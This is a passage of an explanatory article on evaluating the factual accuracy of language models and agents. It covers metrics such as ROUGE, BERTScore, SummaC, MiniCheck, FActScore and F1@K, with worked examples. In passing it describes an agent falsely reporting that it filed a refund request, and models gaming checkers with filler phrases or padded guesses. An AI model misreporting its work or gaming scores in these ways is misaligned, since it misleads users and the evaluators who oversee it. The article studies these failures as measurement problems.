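# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models and agents: automatic metrics, human ratings, diagnostic test sets and their limits

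## What does it mean to measure whether a language model is accurate?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The prediction step does not check the text against the world, so a fluent answer can be wrong, and wrong answers tend to read like right ones. This fault is usually called hallucination, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

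The "or" in that definition joins two different faults, and a test can count either or both, so "accuracy" is too loose a word to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators, advises testers to first fix a "measurement construct", a precise statement of the concept they want to test. The hallucination rate, the share of outputs that a test counts as false or unsupported, also needs a precise definition. One benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) may divide by the number of questions asked, another by the number the model tried to answer, and a third by the number of claims in long answers. These rates can differ widely for the same model.

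### Agents, transcripts and end states

An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as search, files or databases. Ordinary software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, gives it a list of the tools. The model writes a tool call, a short structured instruction such as a search query or a request to change a database entry. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and its harness together.

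After an agent's run, an evaluator can inspect the transcript and the end state. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of the database, files or other environment when the agent stops. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked". That message is in the transcript, but the evaluator can only confirm that the booking exists by checking the end state, in this case the airline's database. The order record there is stronger evidence than even a confirmation page on the agent's screen.

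### Factuality and grounding

A claim is a statement in a model's output whose truth someone can check. Factuality means that a claim agrees with the best available evidence about the world. Grounding means that a given source, such as a supplied document or a cited page, supports the claim, whether or not the source is right. Researchers often call grounding "faithfulness".

A made-up disease shows how the two come apart. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two blog posts and two research reports about it online. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that by April several chatbots were describing the condition as real, and that some scientists cited the bogus reports. Now take the claim that bixonimania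 is an eye condition linked to computer screens, with a citation to one of those reports. A checker who compares the claim with the cited passage finds a match, so the claim is grounded. It is also false, because there is no such disease. (At least one report included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", so the grounding verdict itself depends on how much of the source the checker reads.)

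A claim can also be true without being supported by the source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) works through the cases for a question with a short reference answer. Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference is "Jane Austen". The answer "Jane Austen" is both factually correct and grounded in the reference. "Charles Dickens" fails both criteria, as does "Jane Austen" with a false date attached. If an answer gives the correct name and adds a true detail that the reference lacks, it is factually correct, but the extra detail counts as a hallucination under the grounding criterion. A test that labels answers by grounding and reports the result as an error rate will penalise models for adding correct details that are missing from the reference.

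Some evaluators score correctness and faithfulness separately, as *Orbit AI* (2026) does in its study of tool-using agents that answer questions about company documents. An agent can be faithful but incorrect if it replies that the evidence is missing when the question was answerable, or correct but unfaithful if it adds an unsupported remark to the expected answer. The faithfulness measure is a fixed comparison with the retrieved evidence, the expected values and a list of forbidden values, which, according to the study, does not amount to checking every statement.

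The vocabulary is also unsettled. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories. Individual examples can be hard to classify. In one from Alansari and Luqman, a passage states that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and a model dates the painting to the 17th century. They classify the model's output as unfaithful to the passage, but the passage gives no date, so only a reader who knows when Leonardo lived would notice the error.

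### Memory, documents and search

What a test can measure also depends on where the model gets its information. In closed-book answering, the model has only what it learned in training. When it answers from a supplied document, the main question is whether the document supports the answer, which is called grounding. When it answers with search, it has to find sources, choose among them and read them correctly, and it can make an error at any of these steps.

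The results for one model can differ sharply between these settings. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models in all three settings and on questions about images, then averaged the four accuracy scores. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, both since superseded, had similar averages of 52.0 and 51.3. However, o3 scored 57.1 on closed-book questions and 36.2 on supplied documents, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 and 62.1. With search, they scored 74.8 and 73.2. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn very little from the average.

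The difference between two columns does not measure the benefit of search, though, because each setting has its own questions. For the closed-book set, the team deliberately picked questions that were hard for a group of open-source models.

### Three families of tool, and the gold label

Automatic metrics are programs that score a model's text. Older ones measure how much the text overlaps with a reference text in wording or meaning. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) notes that this does not measure factual correctness. Newer ones use a judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) or a verifier (a system that looks for evidence on a claim before giving a verdict).

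Human raters read the output and mark what is false or unsupported, sometimes using sources and sometimes relying on their own expertise.

A diagnostic test set is built to isolate one ability or type of error, such as recalling obscure dates or resisting a false premise in the question.

In practice, evaluators combine test sets, automatic metrics and human ratings. They take questions from a test set, use an automatic judge to grade the model's answers, and have people grade a sample to check whether the judge is reliable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this human check. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to measure what is easy to score automatically, which may not be what they wanted to know.

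Test sets, automatic metrics and human ratings all depend on a gold label, the verdict or answer treated as correct. For a test set, it is the answer key. For a metric, it is the reference or evidence behind each score, and also the human verdicts that the developers used to validate the metric. The majority verdict of human raters often becomes the gold label for the other methods. One of Cheng and colleagues' image questions asks when a particular Mexican locomotive was introduced, and the human-written key gives 1949. A model answered that the locomotive's model line dated from 1939 and the unit itself from 1945, and the judge marked a contradiction because the dates conflicted with the key. Some keys contain errors, which make the scores based on them wrong too.

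### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a verifier reads 100 claims, of which 5 are false according to the gold labels. It flags 8 claims as false, and 4 of those really are. Precision is the share of flagged claims that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of false claims that the verifier caught. With "hits" for false claims flagged, "false alarms" for true claims flagged and "misses" for false claims passed over:

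$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.50$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80$$

Which one matters more depends on the use. In the Network's example of a hiring tool, a firm afraid of missing strong candidates wants recall, and a firm that wants to keep out unqualified ones wants precision. F1 combines the two into a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

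$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.62$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95% here, because the 4 hits and the 91 true claims left alone make 95 correct verdicts out of 100. A verifier that never flags anything would also score 95%, but its recall would be zero. Rahman and colleagues warn that the standard scores can mislead when one label is much rarer than the other, and false claims are often the rare ones.

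F1 can also mislead, because the same judge can have different F1 scores on the same data depending on which class is measured. When Cheng and colleagues compared their judge for image answers with human annotators, its precision in finding contradictions was 63.4% and its recall 78.3%, for an F1 of 70.1. For the class "no contradiction", the F1 was 86.3. The average of the two, known as macro F1, was 78.2.

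Many detectors give each claim a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates such a detector across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of true claims wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half:

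$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one false and one true claim. The false claim scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC does not depend on how rare false claims are, but users need to consider this because it affects precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually false. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, the detector raises 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 0.89. If only 50 are false, the same detector with the same AUROC raises 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 0.30.

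### Agreement between raters

Human verdicts need a check too, and the usual one is whether two people who rate the same claims agree. Raw agreement flatters them when most claims are fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two raters read 100 claims and each flags 5 as false, with 2 flags in common. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 claims that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 0.94. Two people who each flagged 5% of claims at random would both flag a given claim with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.905, so kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure is fair because the raters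 flagged 8 different claims between them and agreed on only 2. If each had flagged half the claims and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

### A running example: the refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its reply linked to a page on the airline's website where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduced rate, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The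 case shows that a chatbot's wrong answer can cause financial loss even when it links to the correct policy, but it is not evidence about language models, because Air Canada gave no information about the nature of the chatbot.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find an airline's refund rule for bereavement, file a refund request and report back. The agent replies that the airline accepts requests for 90 days after the ticket's issue, cites the airline's bereavement page, and says it has read the page and filed the request. This reply can be false in several separate ways.

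| Part of the reply | Evidence that settles it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The fact: requests are open for 90 days | The airline's actual policy | The airline refuses requests after travel |
| The citation: the page supports the rule | The text of the page | The page contradicts the rule or does not mention it |
| The account of the work: "I read the page" | The transcript | No tool call opened the page |
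| The account of the result: "I filed the request" | The end state | The airline's system holds no request, an error known as false success |

These errors can occur in almost any combination. If the airline's page is out of date, the citation can support the stated rule even though the rule is wrong. Even when the rule and the citation are both right, the traveller may have no refund on file.

Anthropic's guide describes a hypothetical test of a support agent handling a customer's refund. A judge checks, among other things, that the reply is grounded in the policy the agent looked up. Code checks that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity. If the policy on file were wrong, a reply that repeated it would still pass the grounding check. If the refund failed, the refund check would give the same result whether the agent admitted the failure or announced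 a success.

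## Why do metrics that compare texts miss false statements?

Researchers who build translation or summarisation systems need automatic scores because they have thousands of outputs to grade after every change. They often have a human-written reference text for each output, and the earliest widely used metrics count the words that the output and the reference share.

BLEU, published in 2002 for machine translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, for lengths of one to four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, followed in 2004. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with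 gaps allowed. For ROUGE, precision is the share of the output's words that the reference contains, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the output contains.

### The treaty example

If the reference is "The treaty was signed in Vienna on 4 May 1998" and an output changes only the year to 1989, the two sentences share nine of their ten words. ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.90.

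Now take a true paraphrase: "Delegates put their names to the agreement in the Austrian capital on 4 May 1998". It has 15 words, and six of them find a partner in the reference: "the", "in", "on", "4", "May" and "1998". (The paraphrase has "the" twice, but the reference has it only once, so it counts once.)

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{15} = 0.40 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.60}{0.40 + 0.60} = 0.48$$

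The false sentence scores almost twice as high as the true one, and the gap is wider when a metric compares longer runs of words. ROUGE-2 is 0.89 for the false sentence and 0.26 for the paraphrase, and BLEU is 0.88 and 0.18. No threshold accepts the paraphrase and rejects the wrong year, because "1998" counts for no more than "in". Adding a second reference with different wording would raise the paraphrase's score, but the false sentence would still score 0.90.

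BERTScore (2019) compares words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A language model called BERT turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. The metric pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. A paraphrase now scores better, because "agreement" can match "treaty". But the metric still barely penalizes a wrong year, because "1989" and "1998" appear in the same kinds of sentence and so have similar embeddings, as do "increased" and "decreased". *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of these metrics and notes that embedding-based scores track fluency and relevance better than word counts do, but often fail to separate fluent hallucinations from true content.

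### Entailment classifiers

A different approach, natural language inference, tests the logical relation between two texts. A classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. With the Vienna sentence as the premise, a good classifier should find that it contradicts the 1989 version. The classifier should also find that it entails the paraphrase, if the classifier has learned that Vienna is the Austrian capital.

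Classifiers of this kind did badly on summaries at first, partly because their training examples were pairs of short sentences. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built a classifier called FactCC with training data made for the purpose:

1. A program picks a random sentence from a news article. The article supports it, so its label is "consistent".
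2. Translation software turns the sentence into another language and back, which gives a consistent paraphrase.
3. Simple rules corrupt the sentences by negating a verb or by swapping a pronoun, a name or a number. These get the label "inconsistent".
4. BERT trains on the article and sentence together and learns to predict the label.

On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. The same model trained on standard inference or fact-checking data reached about 52%, barely better than guessing. The rules imitate the errors that FactCC's developers had seen most often in summaries, so the classifier depends on that list. In later tests in *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), FactCC scored 75.9% on its own test set but below 60% on two others.

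Laban and colleagues thought that entailment models had failed on summaries because they read too much text at once. They illustrate this with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. An entailment model that read both texts whole gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. SummaC instead runs the model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence. In the resulting matrix, each row is a document sentence, each column is a summary sentence, and each entry is a probability of entailment:

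| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the best support any document sentence gives to that summary sentence. Here those values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the summary's score is their mean, 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

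Averaging can hide one false sentence in a long summary. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would average 0.89. Summary sentences that combine facts from two places in the document are also a problem, because no single document sentence entails them.

A trained version of SummaC sorts each column's values into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin, instead of using only the highest value. On six datasets of news summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so a metric that always gives the same answer scores 50%. These figures slightly overstate how well all the metrics work in practice, because the team tuned a separate threshold for each dataset on labelled examples, which someone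 with a new kind of text won't have.

### Question-answering metrics

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed a metric called QAGS, which checks whether a summary and its source give the same answers to the same questions. One model picks a phrase in the summary, say "4 May 1989", and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "When did the delegates sign the treaty?" Another model answers the question from the source and returns "4 May 1998". A program scores how well the two answers match and averages the results over all questions. The mismatched answers also show a reader which words are in dispute.

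Question-answering metrics can still miss false statements if they compare answers by counting shared words. "4 May 1989" and "4 May 1998" share two of their three words, so they get an F1 of 0.67. The related metric Q² avoids this by giving the two answers to an entailment model. QAFactEval (2022) is an improved metric that follows the same question-and-answer steps as QAGS. Writing the questions is slow, though. In Laban and colleagues' speed test, the question-answering metric QuestEval processed about 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430.

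### Tests of the metrics

Developers usually validated a new metric on one task or dataset. Three later projects tested many metrics side by side.

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) took 500 pairs of source text and human-written summary from each of three collections, put one, two or three errors into each summary, and scored the results against the source with ten metrics. A sound metric should give lower scores as errors are added. On one-sentence BBC summaries, ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 10.61 for the intact summaries. It rose to 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 with one, two and three errors such as negated verbs and swapped pronouns. The increases are small, and with only three error levels the trend for ROUGE-1 could be chance (p = 0.10), though ROUGE-L rose in the same way (p = 0.02). The scores probably rose because a wrong word raises the score whenever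 the article contains it. ROUGE-1 did fall when the errors were wrong names.

ROUGE-2 and BERTScore both fell when errors were planted in summaries. But three planted errors lowered BERTScore only from 83.76 to 83.26, while a random summary of another article still scored 80.08. Both metrics were nearly useless on real output. People labelled the errors in 250 machine-written summaries from the BBC collection and 250 from a collection of dialogues. A metric that detects errors should correlate negatively with them, but BERTScore's correlation was only −0.17 for the BBC summaries, the strongest of any metric there, and 0.03 for the dialogues.

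*TRUE* (2022) tests whether metrics can judge a single text. Earlier validation had mostly checked whether a metric ranks summarisation systems in the same order as people do, which doesn't show this. *TRUE* converted 11 hand-labelled datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases to yes-or-no labels and computed the AUROC of 12 metrics on individual examples. The averages leave out two datasets because SummaC's entailment model had trained on data from them. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters had the highest average, 81.5, where 50 is chance. SummaC scored 81.4, Q² 80.7, ROUGE-L 69.2 and BLEU 66.5.

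Word overlap can sometimes detect unsupported statements. On one dialogue dataset, a count of shared words had an AUROC of 86.4, compared with 82.6 for the large entailment model, because the supported replies copied much more from the source than the unsupported ones did. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the overlap metric ROUGE-L scored 49.9, which is about chance. Overlap scores work when errors happen to come with new wording, and users can't know in advance whether they will.

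The team also read 80 examples that the three best metrics all got wrong. They judged the human label to be wrong in 35 of these, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. Some of the apparent metric errors on the hardest cases are therefore errors in the human labels.

The sharpest of the three tests is *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), a set of 889 minimal pairs. Each pair consists of a news summary and a copy into which a person has introduced exactly one error, such as "foreign" for "homegrown" in a story about football squads. The researchers measured AUROC and consistency, which is the share of pairs in which a metric gives the corrupted copy the lower score. The table gives results for the 693 pairs for which they had asked for one of seven specific error types.

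| Metric | What it compares | *TRUE*: mean AUROC | Ma and colleagues: consistency | Ma and colleagues: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of words | 66.5 | 66.1% | 50.6 |
| ROUGE (L in the first test, 2 in the second) | Words in order, or word pairs | 69.2 | 67.2% | 53.2 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 71.4 | 81.4% | 55.0 |
| FactCC | Sentence with whole article | 66.7 | 59.5% | 57.2 |
| SummaC | Sentence with sentence | 81.4 | 68.4% | 55.9 |
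| Q² | Answers, by entailment | 80.7 | 65.7% | 64.2 |
| QAFactEval | Answers | not tested | 84.0% | 71.5 |

BERTScore gave the version with the planted error a lower score in four pairs out of five, yet its AUROC was close to chance, because one wrong word changes the score by less than the ordinary difference between two articles. Comparing scores therefore usually identifies the worse of two versions, but in practice a user has only one. SummaC fell from 81.4 to 55.9. It looks strong on datasets in which bad summaries differ from good ones in many ways, but weak when they differ by a single word.

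ROUGE-2 caught 78% of errors that added information from outside the article, but only 57% of those built from the article's own contents. This is expected of a metric that counts matching words, because an error made of the article's own words leaves more of the matches intact.

### What MiniCheck kept

By 2024 the obvious alternative was to ask a large language model whether a document supports a claim, which was accurate but expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small entailment classifier, with 770 million parameters, built for this task alone. Like FactCC, it is trained on artificial errors, but many of them are in the evidence instead of the claim. For example, given the claim that delegates signed a treaty in Vienna, GPT-4 writes one sentence saying that they signed it at the Hofburg and another saying that the Hofburg is in Vienna. The two sentences support the claim only in combination.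 GPT-4 then writes a document around both sentences, and another version that omits one of them. The second document reads just as well but no longer supports the claim, so the classifier has to learn to combine sentences, which SummaC's matrix can't do. A second method starts from real documents and deletes sentences one at a time. The two methods produced 14,000 training examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

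MiniCheck also uses SummaC's maximum but not its average. It counts a sentence as supported if at least one document supports it, and it judges each sentence separately, so accurate sentences can't offset a false one.

The accompanying benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combined ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, while SummaC's simpler version scored 67.9% and QAFactEval 66.5%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and 107 dollars with GPT-4. Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them, as is common for long answers, lowered MiniCheck's score to 73.3%.

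Progress since then has been slow. The benchmark now has 11 datasets, and in November 2026 the best average on its public leaderboard was 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for their company's three-model system and treat the two scores as statistically indistinguishable. A checker near the top of the leaderboard can still miss a third of unsupported claims. Two of the system's three models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones.

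### Where these metrics are still useful

Researchers still use small entailment checkers where a language model would be too slow or costly. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used one, MiniCheck, to score claims in its training experiments, after comparing it with GPT-4o on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 0.827, against 0.840 for GPT-4o.

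Entailment models are also still used as parts of larger systems. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions with reference answers and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In their cheapest method, a language model splits the text and an entailment classifier checks the pieces. They measured it with Kendall's tau, which would be −1 if the score fell at every step. The method reached −0.96 and −0.94 with two splitting models, compared with −0.70 to −0.86 for language models prompted to grade the whole answer. Those graders were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, now well behind the best, so the result is stronger evidence for the classifier than against today's graders.

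However, a good benchmark score doesn't carry over to new material. A later MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact but exactly 50%, the level of chance, on a set of scientific claims in *ThinknCheck* (2026). On financial claims its F1 was 67.3, which rose to 86.4 after *FISCAL* (2025) trained it on financial examples. When *PremiseCheck* (2026) replaced the usual verifier with this model in a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews, the system's score fell from 63.0 to 54.0. Anyone relying on such a checker should first test it on a few hundred labelled claims of the kind it will check.

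These classifiers can also be gamed. Gharsallah and colleagues cite 2025 work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised MiniCheck's scores. A model trained to raise the score could therefore learn to add filler instead of getting its facts right.

BLEU and ROUGE can measure how close an output's wording is to a reference, and an entailment or question-answering metric can estimate how well a source supports the output. In the refund example, MiniCheck could compare the 90-day rule with the airline's page and might well catch a contradiction, but checking the rest of the agent's reply requires other evidence.

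## How is a long answer checked claim by claim?

A checker such as MiniCheck compares a statement with a supplied document. A page-long biography of Marie Curie comes with no such document, and it may contain forty statements, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on a whole answer, or even on a sentence, is too coarse, so most evaluators now split a long answer into atomic claims and check each one separately.

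### The six steps

Suppose an answer reads: "Delegates signed the treaty in Vienna on 4 May 1989. It ended a border dispute and remains a model of patient diplomacy." The true year is 1998. A claim-by-claim checker then does the following:

1. It splits the text into atomic claims. Here there are four: the delegates signed in Vienna, they signed on 4 May 1989, the treaty ended a border dispute, and the treaty is a model of patient diplomacy.
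2. It makes each claim self-contained. "It ended a border dispute" is useless as a search query, so the treaty's name has to replace "it".
3. It drops what nobody can verify, which here is the praise for the diplomacy.
4. It retrieves evidence for each remaining claim, from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a search engine.
5. A language model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
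6. It aggregates the verdicts. Two of the three remaining claims have support, so the answer's factual precision is 0.67.

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

FActScore, the metric that made this method popular, leaves out steps 2 and 3 in its automatic version. It splits each sentence into claims, looks for support for them in Wikipedia and reports precision, the share of claims supported, averaged over the replies in which the model didn't abstain. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies because biographies roughly satisfy the metric's three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source contains no contradictions.

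Human annotators first checked the biographies, at about four dollars each, and an automatic version then produced scores within 2% of theirs. In 2023, the annotators' scores for three now-obsolete systems were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search engine Perplexity. The annotators marked some of Perplexity's facts as irrelevant to the person, often because it had copied them from unrelated search results, but these facts still counted in the denominator. Leaving them out would have raised Perplexity's score to about 85%.

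SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VeriScore* that SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged, then adds one step that rewrites vague references and another that removes irrelevant claims. The splitter still extracts everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", and the relevance check sometimes discards verifiable claims.

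Their own metric, VeriScore, does the first three steps at once. A language model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after. It writes out only claims about a single event or state, with any details of time and place they need, and skips opinions, advice, fiction and personal experiences. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from short stories and 2.08 from biographies. Three raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. An agent's statement "I filed the refund request" would probably go unchecked, because personal experiences are excluded.

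VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. It counts a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it. When people did the same job on 320 claims, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. For the rest, the search results settled nothing. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, so a precision of 60% does not mean that 40% of the claims are false. (Snippets are also poor evidence for reasons that matter more when the model under test can search.)

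Checking an answer this way is slow. A 14-sentence answer yields about 23 claims and needs roughly 60 model calls and searches, which take 100 seconds. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on VeriScore's output to split an answer into claims and judge them in one pass. The search happens before the answer is split, so each sentence serves as a query, and the model reads all the snippets together. This is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and the scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models.

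VeriFastScore and VeriScore agree much less on individual claims. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore reproduced 66% with the same verdict, gave 17.6% a different verdict and missed 15%. VeriFastScore is good enough to rank models, but VeriScore, though slower, is better for finding which sentences to correct.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
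| Splitting | Every sentence, into atomic facts | As FActScore | Verifiable claims only, with their details | As VeriScore, but for the whole answer at once |
| Self-contained claims | No step for this | Separate rewriting step | While splitting, from nearby sentences | In the same pass |
| Dropping claims | None in the automatic version | Relevance check | Skips opinions, advice and fiction | As VeriScore |
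| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google, one query per claim | Google, one query per sentence |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K | F1@K, with a different recall |

### What F1@K rewards

Precision alone favours short answers, because a model that makes one safe claim and stops scores 100%. SAFE therefore added a form of recall. The tester picks a number K of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. If S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims:

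$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer without any supported claim scores 0. Here are two replies to the same question, with K = 30:

| Reply | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Long | 27 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The long reply scores higher although it has more than four times as many unsupported claims. With K = 20, the short reply would score higher, by 0.90 to 0.86, and the order changes at K = 22. Neither the replies nor the question determines which K is right. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so adding a model that makes many claims can change every model's score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports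 that F1@K moved by more than 0.1 for identical answers when the set of models used to determine K changed.

The formula also rewards guessing. When S is below K, it simplifies to 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short reply scored 0.72, so any extra claim with a better than 36% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. A model trained to maximise F1@K would therefore learn to add claims that are more likely to fail the check than to pass it.

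The VeriFastScore paper defines recall as min(T/K, 1), which counts all verifiable claims, whether or not they are supported. A reply can therefore reach full recall with false claims, which lower only its precision.

### The same text, split differently

Precision depends on what counts as one claim. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split biographies written by 12 models into claims using six methods. FActScore gave different results for the same texts depending on the method. To compare the methods, the team introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. It ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, with the team's own method scoring highest. That method learns from examples that break sentences into single properties and relations, an idea from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. It also produced a lower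 FActScore than most of the other methods.

Some splitters also add claims that the original text doesn't make. One that relied on grammatical analysis turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against the sentence it came from and deleting those that fail, so that the splitter's mistakes aren't counted against the model under test. This check removed about 4 claims per biography from the grammatical splitter's output and 1.2 of 43.5 from the output of their own splitter.

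An answer can be split badly and still get a high DecompScore. SAFE broke a single statement about a museum into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two more claims that it is one of the best. A sentence can support all four claims, so they would raise DecompScore, but they would also make one fact count several times in a precision score.

VeriScore has the opposite problem because it keeps details attached. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" stays a single claim, and if only the year is wrong, the entire claim fails. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the population figure as a core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The verifier checks everything together but marks which part is wrong, so an answer with the wrong year loses only one point out of three. On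 157 ChatGPT biographies with human scores, TriQua's average error was 4 to 10% lower than VeriScore's. With the main verifying model, for example, it fell from 0.090 to 0.082, a small gain for a more complicated procedure.

### Lost context, hedges and attributions

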